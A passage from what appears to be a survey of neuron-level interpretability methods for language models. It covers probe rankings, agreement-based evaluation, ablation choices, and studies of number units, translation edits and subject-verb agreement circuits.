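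No tag corresponded to a single dedicated latent. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" needed about four latents, nouns 34 and adjectives about 81. Bondielli and colleagues caution that these counts mostly reflect how many different words each category contains. A few latents for individual words cover all the conjunctions, just as a detector for "the" covers most determiners.

On new text, the groups were still active on about 95% of the words they were meant for, but they were also active on many others. By the study's figures, an average noun activated nearly three of the 17 groups. In artificial short sentences such as "I see the dog", only 19% of the group activations were for the right tag. Some latents in the groups responded to whichever word came first in the sentence. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of a sentence, activity that had seemed to be a response to the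 pronoun "I" moved to the number.

A classifier using the 498 latents from all the groups tagged 89% of words correctly. Accuracy fell to 69% when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of these latents with random ones, and to 23% when they replaced all of them, which shows that the selection matters. But a random latent is probably inactive on nearly all words, so random latents that are active about as often as the selected ones would have made a harder and fairer comparison. A probe on random tags reached only 54%, but the model's word embeddings, which contain no information about context, reached 88%. Much of the success may therefore come from recognising words and their usual tags.

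This study used the tags to choose the groups instead of clustering first and labelling afterwards. Its results also don't apply to neurons, because the autoencoder calculates each latent from all 4,096 activations. A latent that is active only on conjunctions could exist in a layer where no single neuron is active only on them.

### From a cluster to one of its members

A cluster that matches "plural noun" on new text, and passes the permutation test, is evidence about the cluster. How much it says about one neuron depends on how closely the neuron follows the rest. Let m be the correlation between the cluster's average activation and the label, and ρ the correlation between the neuron and that average. The neuron's own correlation with the label must then lie between

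ρm − √[(1 − ρ²)(1 − m²)] and ρm + √[(1 − ρ²)(1 − m²)].

| ρ (neuron and cluster) | m (cluster and label) | Possible correlation of neuron and label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.71 |

A neuron that follows its cluster closely can still be uncorrelated with the label, as the top row shows. When both correlations are positive, the neuron is certain to correlate positively with the label only if ρ² + m² is greater than 1. Giving a neuron its cluster's label is fairly safe if the neuron nearly copies the cluster's average, but it is little more than a guess in a cluster whose members have an average correlation of 0.3.

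It is better to score the neuron by itself, against the same label and on text that wasn't used for the clustering or the matching. B would fail this test. The sign of the score also matters, because clusters based on |r| can include a neuron that is less active on plurals, which "active on plurals" would misdescribe. Removing the neuron and scoring the rest of the cluster again shows whether the match depended on it. None of these checks shows that the model uses the neuron, which takes an intervention. The same applies to groups that researchers form by influence on the model's predictions, like those of Shilov and colleagues.

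## Studies that compare the methods with one another

Nobody knows the true role of any neuron in a language model, so researchers cannot check the methods against known answers. Sajjad and colleagues observe that researchers therefore tend to judge each method by a measure that closely resembles it, asking people whether a visualisation looks convincing and using a classifier's accuracy to judge neurons that a classifier selected. Most methods will look good by such measures, which makes it hard to choose between them.

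### Swapping probes and rankings

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that the usual test of a probe does not separate the quality of its neuron ranking from the quality of the probe itself. A researcher trains a probe, uses it to rank neurons by their importance for a label, and reports how accurately the same kind of probe predicts the label from the top neurons. High accuracy may mean that the ranking is good, or that the probe does well with almost any neurons.

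These invented accuracies show how the usual test can mislead:

| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 90% | 92% |
| Probe 2 | 82% | 85% |

If ranking 1 came from probe 1 and ranking 2 from probe 2, the usual test would compare 90% with 85% and rate ranking 1 higher, even though both probes do better with ranking 2.

Antverg and Belinkov made this kind of exchange with real rankings. One came from a linear probe's weights and another from the Gaussian probe's greedy search. They also introduced a third, Probeless, which involves no probe. It gives each neuron the score

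Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|,

where q(z) is the neuron's average activation on words with the value z, such as "plural", and the sum runs over all pairs of values. For an attribute with two values, the ranking is the same as ranking by the size of the mean difference.

Antverg and Belinkov studied the 768 outputs of each of layers 2, 7 and 12 in two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. The text was in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, and the labels covered 13 attributes, including number, tense, gender and part of speech. For each model's 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, they gave both probes up to 150 neurons from each of seven rankings: the three just described, the same three in reverse, and a random one.

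In almost half of the combinations, the best-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the worst-ranked, whichever probe used them. In the other combinations, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with the worst-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons, and sometimes the reverse happened.

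Some of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity on control tasks in every combination. The Gaussian probe did unusually well on part of speech, where many labels are closed classes and therefore easy to memorise. It did badly when few or none of the informative neurons had bell-shaped activations, and was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

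Rankings can be compared more fairly by testing them with the same probe. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used only a few neurons, but its own ranking was better with more neurons. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the greedy search that produces the Gaussian ranking is good at finding a few informative neurons but misses more of the good sets as the list grows. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than the other two.

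The rankings also differed in consistency across languages. The Probeless lists of 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, compared with about 13 expected for two random lists drawn from 768 neurons. The Gaussian lists rarely overlapped much. Antverg and Belinkov think this low overlap may be a weakness of the Gaussian ranking. But that ranking uses a greedy search, which gains little from adding a near copy of a neuron it has already chosen. It might therefore select one copy for Spanish and another for French even if the same group of neurons encoded number in both.

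### From predicting an attribute to changing it

Antverg and Belinkov also object that the usual test shows only what the neurons encode, not what the model uses. They therefore changed the top neurons in each ranking and examined the words the model produced. They did this only in English, Spanish and French because they needed software that could analyse the new words.

The researchers learned little from setting neurons to zero. In most cases, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the number of errors. When they zeroed more, the model tended to produce common words such as "and", and eventually meaningless punctuation. Zeroing the worst-ranked neurons first sometimes worked better than zeroing the best-ranked first.

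They had more success with what they call translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point. To change a word from value z to value z′, they set each selected neuron to

old activation + α × (q(z′) − q(z)).

The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased towards zero further down the ranking. A change counted as successful if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" was a success, but changing it to "prepared" was not. Translating the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded for 37% of words and produced errors of any kind for 49%. Setting the same number of neurons to zero produced no successes, and errors for 1% of words.

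The table shows some results for layer 12 of multilingual BERT. Each cell gives the success rate at the point where translating more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
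| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Across all three layers and eight language-attribute pairs, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases and the linear ranking in the other five. In XLM-R the two were closer, with Probeless ahead in 11 cases, the linear ranking ahead in eight, and five ties. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best at choosing small sets for prediction, was usually last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information neurons encode overlaps with the information the model uses but is not the same.

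This comparison is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks, although the claim is very plausible. The translation moves each neuron in proportion to its difference in means, which is also what Probeless ranks by. For an attribute with two values, Probeless selects exactly the neurons with the largest differences, so it may do better partly because its neurons move further. Antverg and Belinkov set out to avoid a similar problem, in which the test resembles one of the methods. Neuron B, which helped a probe to predict plurals but had a mean difference of zero, would not move at all, so the test could not show whether the model uses it.

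The Gaussian ranking has a different disadvantage. If ten neurons carry nearly the same information about gender, one or two may be enough for prediction, so the greedy search is unlikely to select the rest. But changing only one or two may have little effect on the output while the others still indicate the original gender. The ranking could therefore do badly in this test even if the model used every top-ranked neuron.

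Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words, so the model only had to reproduce words that it could see. Their successes show that some neurons affect which form of a word the model reproduces, but not that the same neurons help it make a verb agree with its subject.

### Judging methods by their agreement

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, also distrust classifier accuracy. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish words with a given part-of-speech tag from an equal number of other words. With 100 neurons chosen at random from a BERT layer, the classifiers were 92% accurate on average. Accuracy was 96% with the 100 neurons that Probeless ranked highest, and 98% with those chosen by the best method in that comparison. Because random neurons do this well, high accuracy is poor evidence that a method has found the right neurons.

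Fan and colleagues propose judging a method by its agreement with other methods, because they assume that neurons selected by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared Probeless, IoU, the Gaussian probe and three linear probes, which used a penalty on absolute weights (lasso), a penalty on squared weights (ridge) or both (elastic net). They used each method to select the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for 20 part-of-speech tags, three semantic tags and ten chunking labels in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

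One score, AvgOverlap, is the average intersection over union between a method's list of neurons and each of the other methods' lists. If two lists of ten share five neurons, their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. The other score, NeuronVote, also takes the order of the neurons into account. Neurons get points for their positions on each method's list, with more points for higher positions. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and a method's score is the overlap between its list and the consensus list. Fan and colleagues left the method they were scoring out of the vote.

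For part-of-speech tags in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12, the scores were:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless had the highest NeuronVote score in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer for part of speech, and in six of nine for semantic tags. Its score also fell less between layer 6 and the last layer of BERT, from 0.550 to 0.515, while the elastic net's fell from 0.544 to 0.391. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to highly correlated neurons, which would make a probe's choice among them less predictable.

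Their summary that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons overstates the overlap. Of the pairs they discuss, only Probeless with the elastic net (66%) and the elastic net with lasso (64%) exceed that figure. Ridge overlapped with the other methods by at most 29%. Probeless and IoU, which both score neurons without training a probe, overlapped by only 30%.

Agreement can also mislead if several methods make the same mistake. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could raise one another's scores and lower everyone else's. This is a real concern because half of their six methods were linear probes. But ridge agreed rather little with the other two linear probes, and the method with the top score wasn't a probe.

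MeanSelect, a method they introduce as a demonstration, illustrates the problem better. It divides a neuron's mean difference by the range of its activations on the concept. It scored between 0.40 and 0.48 in BERT and overlapped most with Probeless, as expected, since the two formulas differ only slightly. The score shows that MeanSelect resembles established methods, but not whether dividing by the range is an improvement.

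A method could also score badly because it finds good neurons that the others miss. Fan and colleagues consider this more of a theoretical than a practical problem if the voters are diverse. But the Gaussian method may already be an example. If its greedy search skips near copies, it will disagree with methods that score every neuron separately, even when its selection is good.

Even diverse methods use the same activations and labels, so they could all misclassify a neuron that detects only "the" as a determiner neuron. Checking whether methods agree is more useful for finding mistakes peculiar to one method. For example, a linear probe would give neuron B a large weight but Probeless would not, and that disagreement would be a reason to examine the neuron more closely.

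### Where visual inspection stands

The studies by Antverg and Belinkov and by Fan and colleagues compared only quantitative methods and left out visual inspection. Their tests require a ranking of all 768 neurons for a given label, whereas someone who reads top examples usually starts with one neuron and looks for a label that fits it.

Sajjad and colleagues do set visual inspection beside quantitative methods, although their verdicts come from reviewing the literature and not from an experiment:

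| Method | Can handle many neurons | Needs a person to interpret | Needs labels | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Poorly | Yes | No | Subjective; too laborious for a whole network; struggles with polysemantic neurons; misses group neurons; some neurons have no visible pattern |
| Corpus scores, such as IoU | Well | No | Yes | Consider each neuron separately, so they miss group neurons |
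| Probes | Well | No | Yes | May memorise the task; can find only annotated concepts; the Gaussian version assumes bell-shaped activations and needs an expensive search to find groups |
| Clustering | Well | Yes | No | Someone must choose the number of clusters; too few combine different neurons, and too many separate similar ones |
| Ablation | Moderately | No | No | Finding groups would mean testing every combination, so researchers use shortcuts that may miss some |

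Visual inspection shares some of these limitations with other methods. Corpus scores also miss group neurons, and ablation does not find them easily. Subjectivity and the amount of human work are more specific to visual inspection. The list of limitations also omits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that a neuron's top examples can suggest a different role in each corpus.

Sajjad and colleagues still consider visual inspection useful in combination with other methods. A probe can reduce thousands of neurons to a few worth inspecting, and a corpus search can find the text that most activates those few. A person can then look for patterns, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their probe's top neurons. This makes the work manageable, but the interpretation remains subjective unless someone tests the resulting description on new text.

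The methods may also suit different concepts. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that visualisation and corpus-based methods tend to find neurons with a narrow focus, such as the ending "-less" or the word "to", while probes tend to find groups of neurons for broad categories such as nouns. If so, two methods can select different neurons without contradicting each other, and neither exchanging probes nor voting would show which method is better for a given concept. Sajjad and colleagues call for a thorough comparison by type of concept.

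Of the experiments described so far, the one in which Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4's descriptions with correlations comes closest to a direct test of reading against scoring. But GPT-4 did the reading, so the result does not show how a careful human reader would compare with a probe.

### Measuring a neuron's contribution

More recent work often ranks neurons by their contribution to the network's computation. *RACE* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) measures "functional consistency", which is high if a neuron makes a large and steady contribution to its component's output across one kind of text, such as computer code. The measure uses no linguistic labels, so it cannot directly identify a plural neuron.

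In a feed-forward block, neuron j adds its activation a multiplied by its output weights w to the block's output. If D is the sum of what all the neurons add, then neuron j's contribution is

e = (a × w) · D / |D|.

If one neuron adds (3, 1) and another adds (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), which has a length of 4. The neurons contribute 3 and 1 to that length, since their second numbers cancel out. A neuron can therefore be very active and still contribute little if other neurons cancel what it adds.

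Wang and colleagues calculate this contribution for every token and score the neuron by a cautious estimate of its average contribution, which is lower when the contributions vary a lot or when there are few tokens. Their main set of code problems produced 98,560 tokens. With that many, a neuron whose contributions had a standard deviation ten times their average would lose only about 5% of its score by their formula, so the score measures average contribution much more than consistency.

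They compared their ranking with several others by setting the top five neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B to zero. They then calculated

log [loss on code / (loss on other tasks + 0.01)],

where each loss is an average relative drop in accuracy, and negative results count as zero. A high value means that the damage was mostly confined to code.

| Neurons ranked by | Feed-forward blocks | Attention |
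|---|---|---|
| Functional consistency | 2.91 | 1.62 |
| Average contribution alone | 2.79 | 1.37 |
| Average size of activation | 2.22 | 1.54 |
| AttnLRP, which traces the answer back through the network | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The new score was the best for feed-forward blocks but not for attention. Even the 2.91 depends heavily on one of the two code tests. Accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 83.5% to zero, while accuracy on MBPP+, the test used to select the neurons, fell only from 82.3% to 74.3%. If only MBPP+ counted as code, the result would be 1.17 for the new score and 1.84 for AttnLRP. The neurons may therefore matter more for some peculiarity of HumanEval+ than for code in general. The new score has a clearer advantage in computation, since it adds less than one ordinary run of the model, whereas the two gradient-based methods add the equivalent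 of about 144.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the search for a grammatical role. They selected neurons using 1,000 Python statements that contained a comprehension, which is a single expression that builds a list or similar collection. They excluded neurons that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, then set the top ten in each layer to zero. The number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16, and the share of those answers that were correct fell from 92.7% to 87.5%. These figures don't show whether the model still solved the problems in which it stopped using comprehensions. Still, the result suggests that a ranking made without a probe can find neurons that affect a particular construction.

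Like the two earlier experiments, this one compares only quantitative methods. It also evaluates neurons in groups, so it doesn't establish what any single neuron does.

### A broader standard of evidence

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey posted as a preprint in July 2026, has not been peer reviewed. It compares methods by reviewing the literature and reports no new experiment. Its main table of methods covers techniques such as sparse autoencoders and activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another. The table has no row for visual inspection or for probes, although the survey discusses probes elsewhere.

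The survey gives the example of a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and comments in Python code, and argues that no single linguistic label would fit it. This is a good reason not to call it a plural neuron without qualification, but a partial description could still be useful, especially if the two responses occur in different kinds of text.

The survey recommends combining several kinds of evidence before making a strong claim about how a model handles grammar. For subject–verb agreement, a researcher would first check that the model prefers "The keys are" to "The keys is". Probes or sparse autoencoders could then suggest where the model represents grammatical number, and activation patching could test whether those parts affect the verb. The effect should persist with different words and with a misleading noun between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". A neuron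 that responds only to "keys", or that tracks the number of the nearest noun, would fail these tests even if every ranking method had placed it first.

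## Interventions: what changes when neurons are switched off

Antverg and Belinkov's edits suggested that the neurons that best predict an attribute are not always the ones the model uses. Only an intervention can show which neurons the model uses, but its result depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation and on whether other neurons can perform the same function.

### Necessity and sufficiency

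A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if controlling the neuron is enough to control the behaviour. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, express both as percentages for subject–verb agreement. They pair a sentence such as "The key to the cabinet" with a partner whose subject has the other number, "The keys to the cabinet". For both, they calculate the agreement gap,

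G = log [p(is) / p(are)],

which is positive if the model prefers the verb that fits the original sentence. In the model pythia-1b, the gap averaged 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their partners.

To test necessity, Yao and colleagues set the neurons to their average activations. To test sufficiency, they swap in the activations from the partner sentence:

necessity = (G original − G averaged) / G original

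sufficiency = (G original − G swapped) / (G original − G partner).

Averaging a set of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced the gap to 0.76, so their necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping them changed the gap to −2.29, so their sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%. The negative gap means the model now tended to prefer "are" after "The key to the cabinet".

A neuron can be sufficient without being necessary, for example if a second neuron carries the same information. A component can also be necessary for agreement only because nearly everything the model does depends on it. Yao and colleagues excluded the first feed-forward block from their search because ablating it damaged the model's output in general.

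Other researchers use "sufficient" for a different test, in which they switch off the other neurons and check whether the behaviour remains. Arora and colleagues call a measure of this kind faithfulness. A neuron that changes the verb when its activation is swapped could still fail this test, because it may have no effect without many other neurons.

### Choosing a value for "off"

The simplest ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, but zero is not always a neutral value. If the activation is always between 3 and 4, the later layers have never received a zero from that neuron. The output may then get worse because zero is unusual, even if the information the neuron normally carries is unimportant. Arora and colleagues mention this risk and use average activations instead in their main tests.

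A neuron's average can also be a value it rarely takes. For Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron, the average would lie between two peaks in the distribution of its values, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting units in image networks to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. Those networks set negative values to zero, so zero is probably a common value for their units.

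For some neurons, zero lies between two meaningful values. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes a neuron that promotes plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular ones when it is negative. Setting it to zero removes its influence in both directions. Replacing the activation with one from another sentence avoids values the neuron could never produce, but the new activation may not match the rest of the network's state.

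### Two units that remember the subject

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) combined ablation, visual inspection and decoding to study one network, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units trained on Wikipedia. The researchers gave the network sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero, one at a time.

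Two units had an exceptional effect. The table shows accuracy on some of the sentence types, with 600 sentences for each. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Beginning of sentence | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
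| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Without unit 988, the network chose the correct verb form only about half the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, when a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb. Without unit 776, the same happened when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 988 the singular unit and 776 the plural unit.

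They also tested on a mixed set of sentences from a real corpus. Ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy on these from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect. Testing only on that corpus would therefore have missed the singular unit.

The researchers plotted the units' gates to see how they store number. As in Karpathy and colleagues' networks, the forget gate f determines how much of its old value a unit keeps, and the input gate i determines how much of a new value it adds. An output gate controls how much of the value reaches the rest of the network. At a singular subject, the singular unit clears its old value (f is low) and stores a new one (i is high). Between the subject and the verb, f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, so "cars" cannot overwrite the number stored at "boy". The output gate opens just before the verb. The plural unit does the same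 for plural subjects.

The plots help explain why each ablation affected only one grammatical number. The singular unit stores a negative value for a singular subject, but its input gate stays nearly shut for a plural one, so the stored value should remain near zero. Setting that value to zero therefore changes little after "The boys", but after "The boy" it gives the unit roughly the value it would have after a plural subject.

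The units' output weights support the same interpretation. Both units had clearly different weights to singular and plural verb forms, while two arbitrary units did not. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in networks trained from different random starting points.

### When removing a unit changes nothing

Ablating any single unit did little harm on short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", although the network needs the subject's number there too. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units also carried the subject's number. They trained a linear classifier to predict it from the network's activity at the subject, then tested the classifier on the activity at later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number.

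The classifier's score was its AUC, the probability that it gives a random plural case a higher score than a random singular one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is consistently wrong. With either number unit alone, the AUC stayed high throughout the sentence. With all the other units, it was fairly high for several words and then fell to 0 around the second noun, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

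Ten units in the second layer behaved in this way and had separate weights to singular and plural verbs. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. So the singular unit carries the subject's number in a short sentence, but removing it has little effect because the other units indicate the same number. When units overlap like this, finding no effect from ablating one of them does not rule out a role for it.

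The number units also need a signal for when to hold a value. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it by training a regression to predict how many phrases were open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, six are open at "teachers" and two at "are". They chose examples in which this number did not simply rise with the word's position. The regression explained 85% of the variation, and a few units had especially large weights.

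A large weight can be misleading, as neuron B showed, so the researchers ablated these units together. In most conditions, this reduced accuracy on sentences with a noun between subject and verb significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size. The researchers then inspected the units one by one and found that unit 1150 was active from the subject until the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even if a clause with its own verb came in between. It had unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative ones to their input gates, so its activity helped them keep their values and block input from new nouns.

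Unlike two other units, unit 1150 had no exceptional effect when removed by itself. The evidence for its role comes from its activity and connections, with some support from the group ablation. Its name also differs from the label used to find it. The regression predicted the number of open phrases, but the plots suggest that the unit tracks whether the main verb is still to come.

### Editing the grammar of a translation

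A researcher can set a neuron to a value that should produce a particular change, rather than removing it. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, tried this on LSTMs that translate United Nations documents from English. They found which neurons in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, best predicted a property of the translated word, then fixed those neurons at a new value during translation. They counted an edit as successful if the corresponding word in the translation had the intended property.

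The best results for English to Spanish were:

| Property changed | Neurons edited | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Editing more neurons did not improve the results for gender. Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense.

Editing the tense neuron affected more words than are included in its success rates. Of 1,225 past-tense words, only 85 still had a purely past-tense translation after the edit, while 820 became present and 311 had no tensed translation. In the other direction, 42% of the words lost their tense without becoming past. Bau and colleagues count these cases as partial successes, but the edit may also have damaged the translations.

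The success rate does not measure whether the translation still makes sense. With α at 0.125, the Spanish for "The interested parties" became "La parte interesada", which is a correct singular. With α at 1, it became "Gran útil", which is also singular but means something like "great useful". When the success rate for tense was highest, the edits lowered the overall BLEU score by about two points.

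Some edits also used values that the neuron could never normally reach. The output of an LSTM neuron is always between −1 and 1, but Bau and colleagues set α to −20 to change the tense of one example in French and to −50 in Chinese. These edits show that forcing the neuron can change the tense, but they don't show that its ordinary activations do. In the Spanish version of the example, setting the neuron to zero was enough to change "apoyó" ("supported") to "apoya" ("supports"), which is much better evidence that ordinary activations affect tense.

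A successful edit does not fully establish a neuron's role. One neuron in an English–Arabic model affected tense, and it was active on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including the irregular "held". But it was also weakly active on "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in s, so "present-tense neuron" is an incomplete description of what activates it.

Bau and colleagues also compared removing individual neurons with removing directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. In one English–Spanish model, removing the top five directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, nearly as much as removing the top 50 neurons. Much of the information that translation depends on may therefore be spread across combinations of neurons rather than held in individual ones.

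### Are readable units more important?

A neuron with an obvious role does not necessarily matter more than one that nobody can interpret. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in 2018. They measured each unit's selectivity, using the same formula as Meyes and colleagues, and then set the unit to zero to see how much the network's predictions worsened.

A unit's selectivity and its importance were hardly related in a small network that recognised handwritten digits (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a larger network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity was a poor guide to importance and might even be harmful.

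They measured importance by performance on all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, failing completely on one of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that single units mattered for particular classes, and more so than random directions, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

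Ablating one unit at a time has the same weakness here as in Lakretz and colleagues' network. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such tests can mislead because units are redundant. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a study that ablated several units together found selectivity mildly beneficial. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues also found that ablating neurons that predict linguistic labels did more damage than ablating the least important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for linguistic or other finer features, so their result is mainly a reason not to assume that a readable neuron is important.

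### One neuron for "an"

In GPT-2 Large, a neuron in the feed-forward block of layer 31 promotes the word "an". Researchers found it by comparing a prompt about picking an apple with the same prompt using "lemon" in place of "apple". The model gave "an" a probability of 64% in the first and preferred "a" in the second. Copying this neuron's activation from the first prompt into the second recovered 50% of the difference in the model's preference between the two words. Copying the whole block's activations recovered only 49%, so the other neurons in it added nothing useful.

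The neuron's output weights match "an" better than they match any other token. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was more often the model's top prediction when the neuron was more active, and it was always the top prediction at the highest activations. These results are good evidence that the neuron promotes "an". But the intervention used a single pair of prompts, and it does not show how the model predicts that the next noun will begin with a vowel. The neuron may only strengthen a prediction computed in earlier layers.

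### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B do the reverse job of promoting words that begin with a vowel once "an" has appeared. To find such groups, the researchers first estimated each neuron's influence on the model's most likely next word ŷ:

influence = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|.

Shilov and colleagues estimated a neuron's influence by multiplying its activation h by the rate at which the log probability changes with h. The result roughly predicts the effect of setting the neuron to zero. For each of ten million texts, they kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups they call communities. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were influential in more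 than 20% of texts.

They tested the groups on new texts by comparing the model's predictions before and after an ablation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the original probability of the next word w and q(w) its probability after the ablation, then

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

summed over all possible next words. It is zero if nothing changes. Suppose there are only two possible words, with original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, a change to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, and a change to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.76.

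For 8,000 texts ending in "an", the researchers made three different ablations in the six layers that contain the six neurons:

| Set to zero | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| All neurons except the six and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 |

If the model had been certain of one word, a divergence of 4.99 would mean that word's probability had fallen to 0.7%, and a divergence of 0.053 would mean it had fallen only to 95%. So the six neurons are necessary as a group. They are also nearly sufficient within their layers, which contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons. The rest of the model, including all the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks in the other 26 layers, continued to work normally.

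Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in those layers, including the six. The other neurons may push the model towards words that do not fit "an", which would do more harm without the six to counteract them. The size of an ablation's effect therefore does not simply measure how much a neuron contributes.

Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 texts, with the other neurons in those layers switched off except for the "always on" ones. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six present and 0.06 with all of them. One neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68 by itself. Yet removing any one of the six while keeping the other five left the divergence at no more than 0.07, so someone who ablated only the layer 14 neuron would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

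Not every group has this kind of backup. In a group that helps copy a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Altogether, the communities accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction in 10.3% of the new texts. A community counted if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7, removing the layer's other neurons instead (except the "always on" ones) caused a divergence of no more than 0.2, and removing both caused a divergence of at least 0.7. The figure falls to 3.3% if one community has to account for at least 12 layers.

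In a smaller run, the communities covered 9.9% of texts, compared with 2.9% for groups whose members were shuffled within each layer. The grouping matters, but some texts meet the criteria even with shuffled groups. The texts that the communities did not cover may depend on larger groups, or the method may have missed the right neurons. The method changes activations only at the last token, so it cannot find groups that work across several words.

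### Following agreement through a network

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits were faithful and nearly complete, the latter meaning that little of the behaviour remained when the circuit was removed. The test sentences included harder cases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete".

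Yao and colleagues' circuit in pythia-1b has only 18 neurons, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. They studied a different model, included an attention head, accepted a partial effect and chose some neurons by hand. The head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, so the whole circuit's high scores do not measure each neuron's contribution.

The circuit suggests a division of labour. Ten neurons respond at the subject, the head carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, and eight neurons in the last two layers affect the choice of verb. The circuit also worked on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, but it failed on some sentences with an added adverb.

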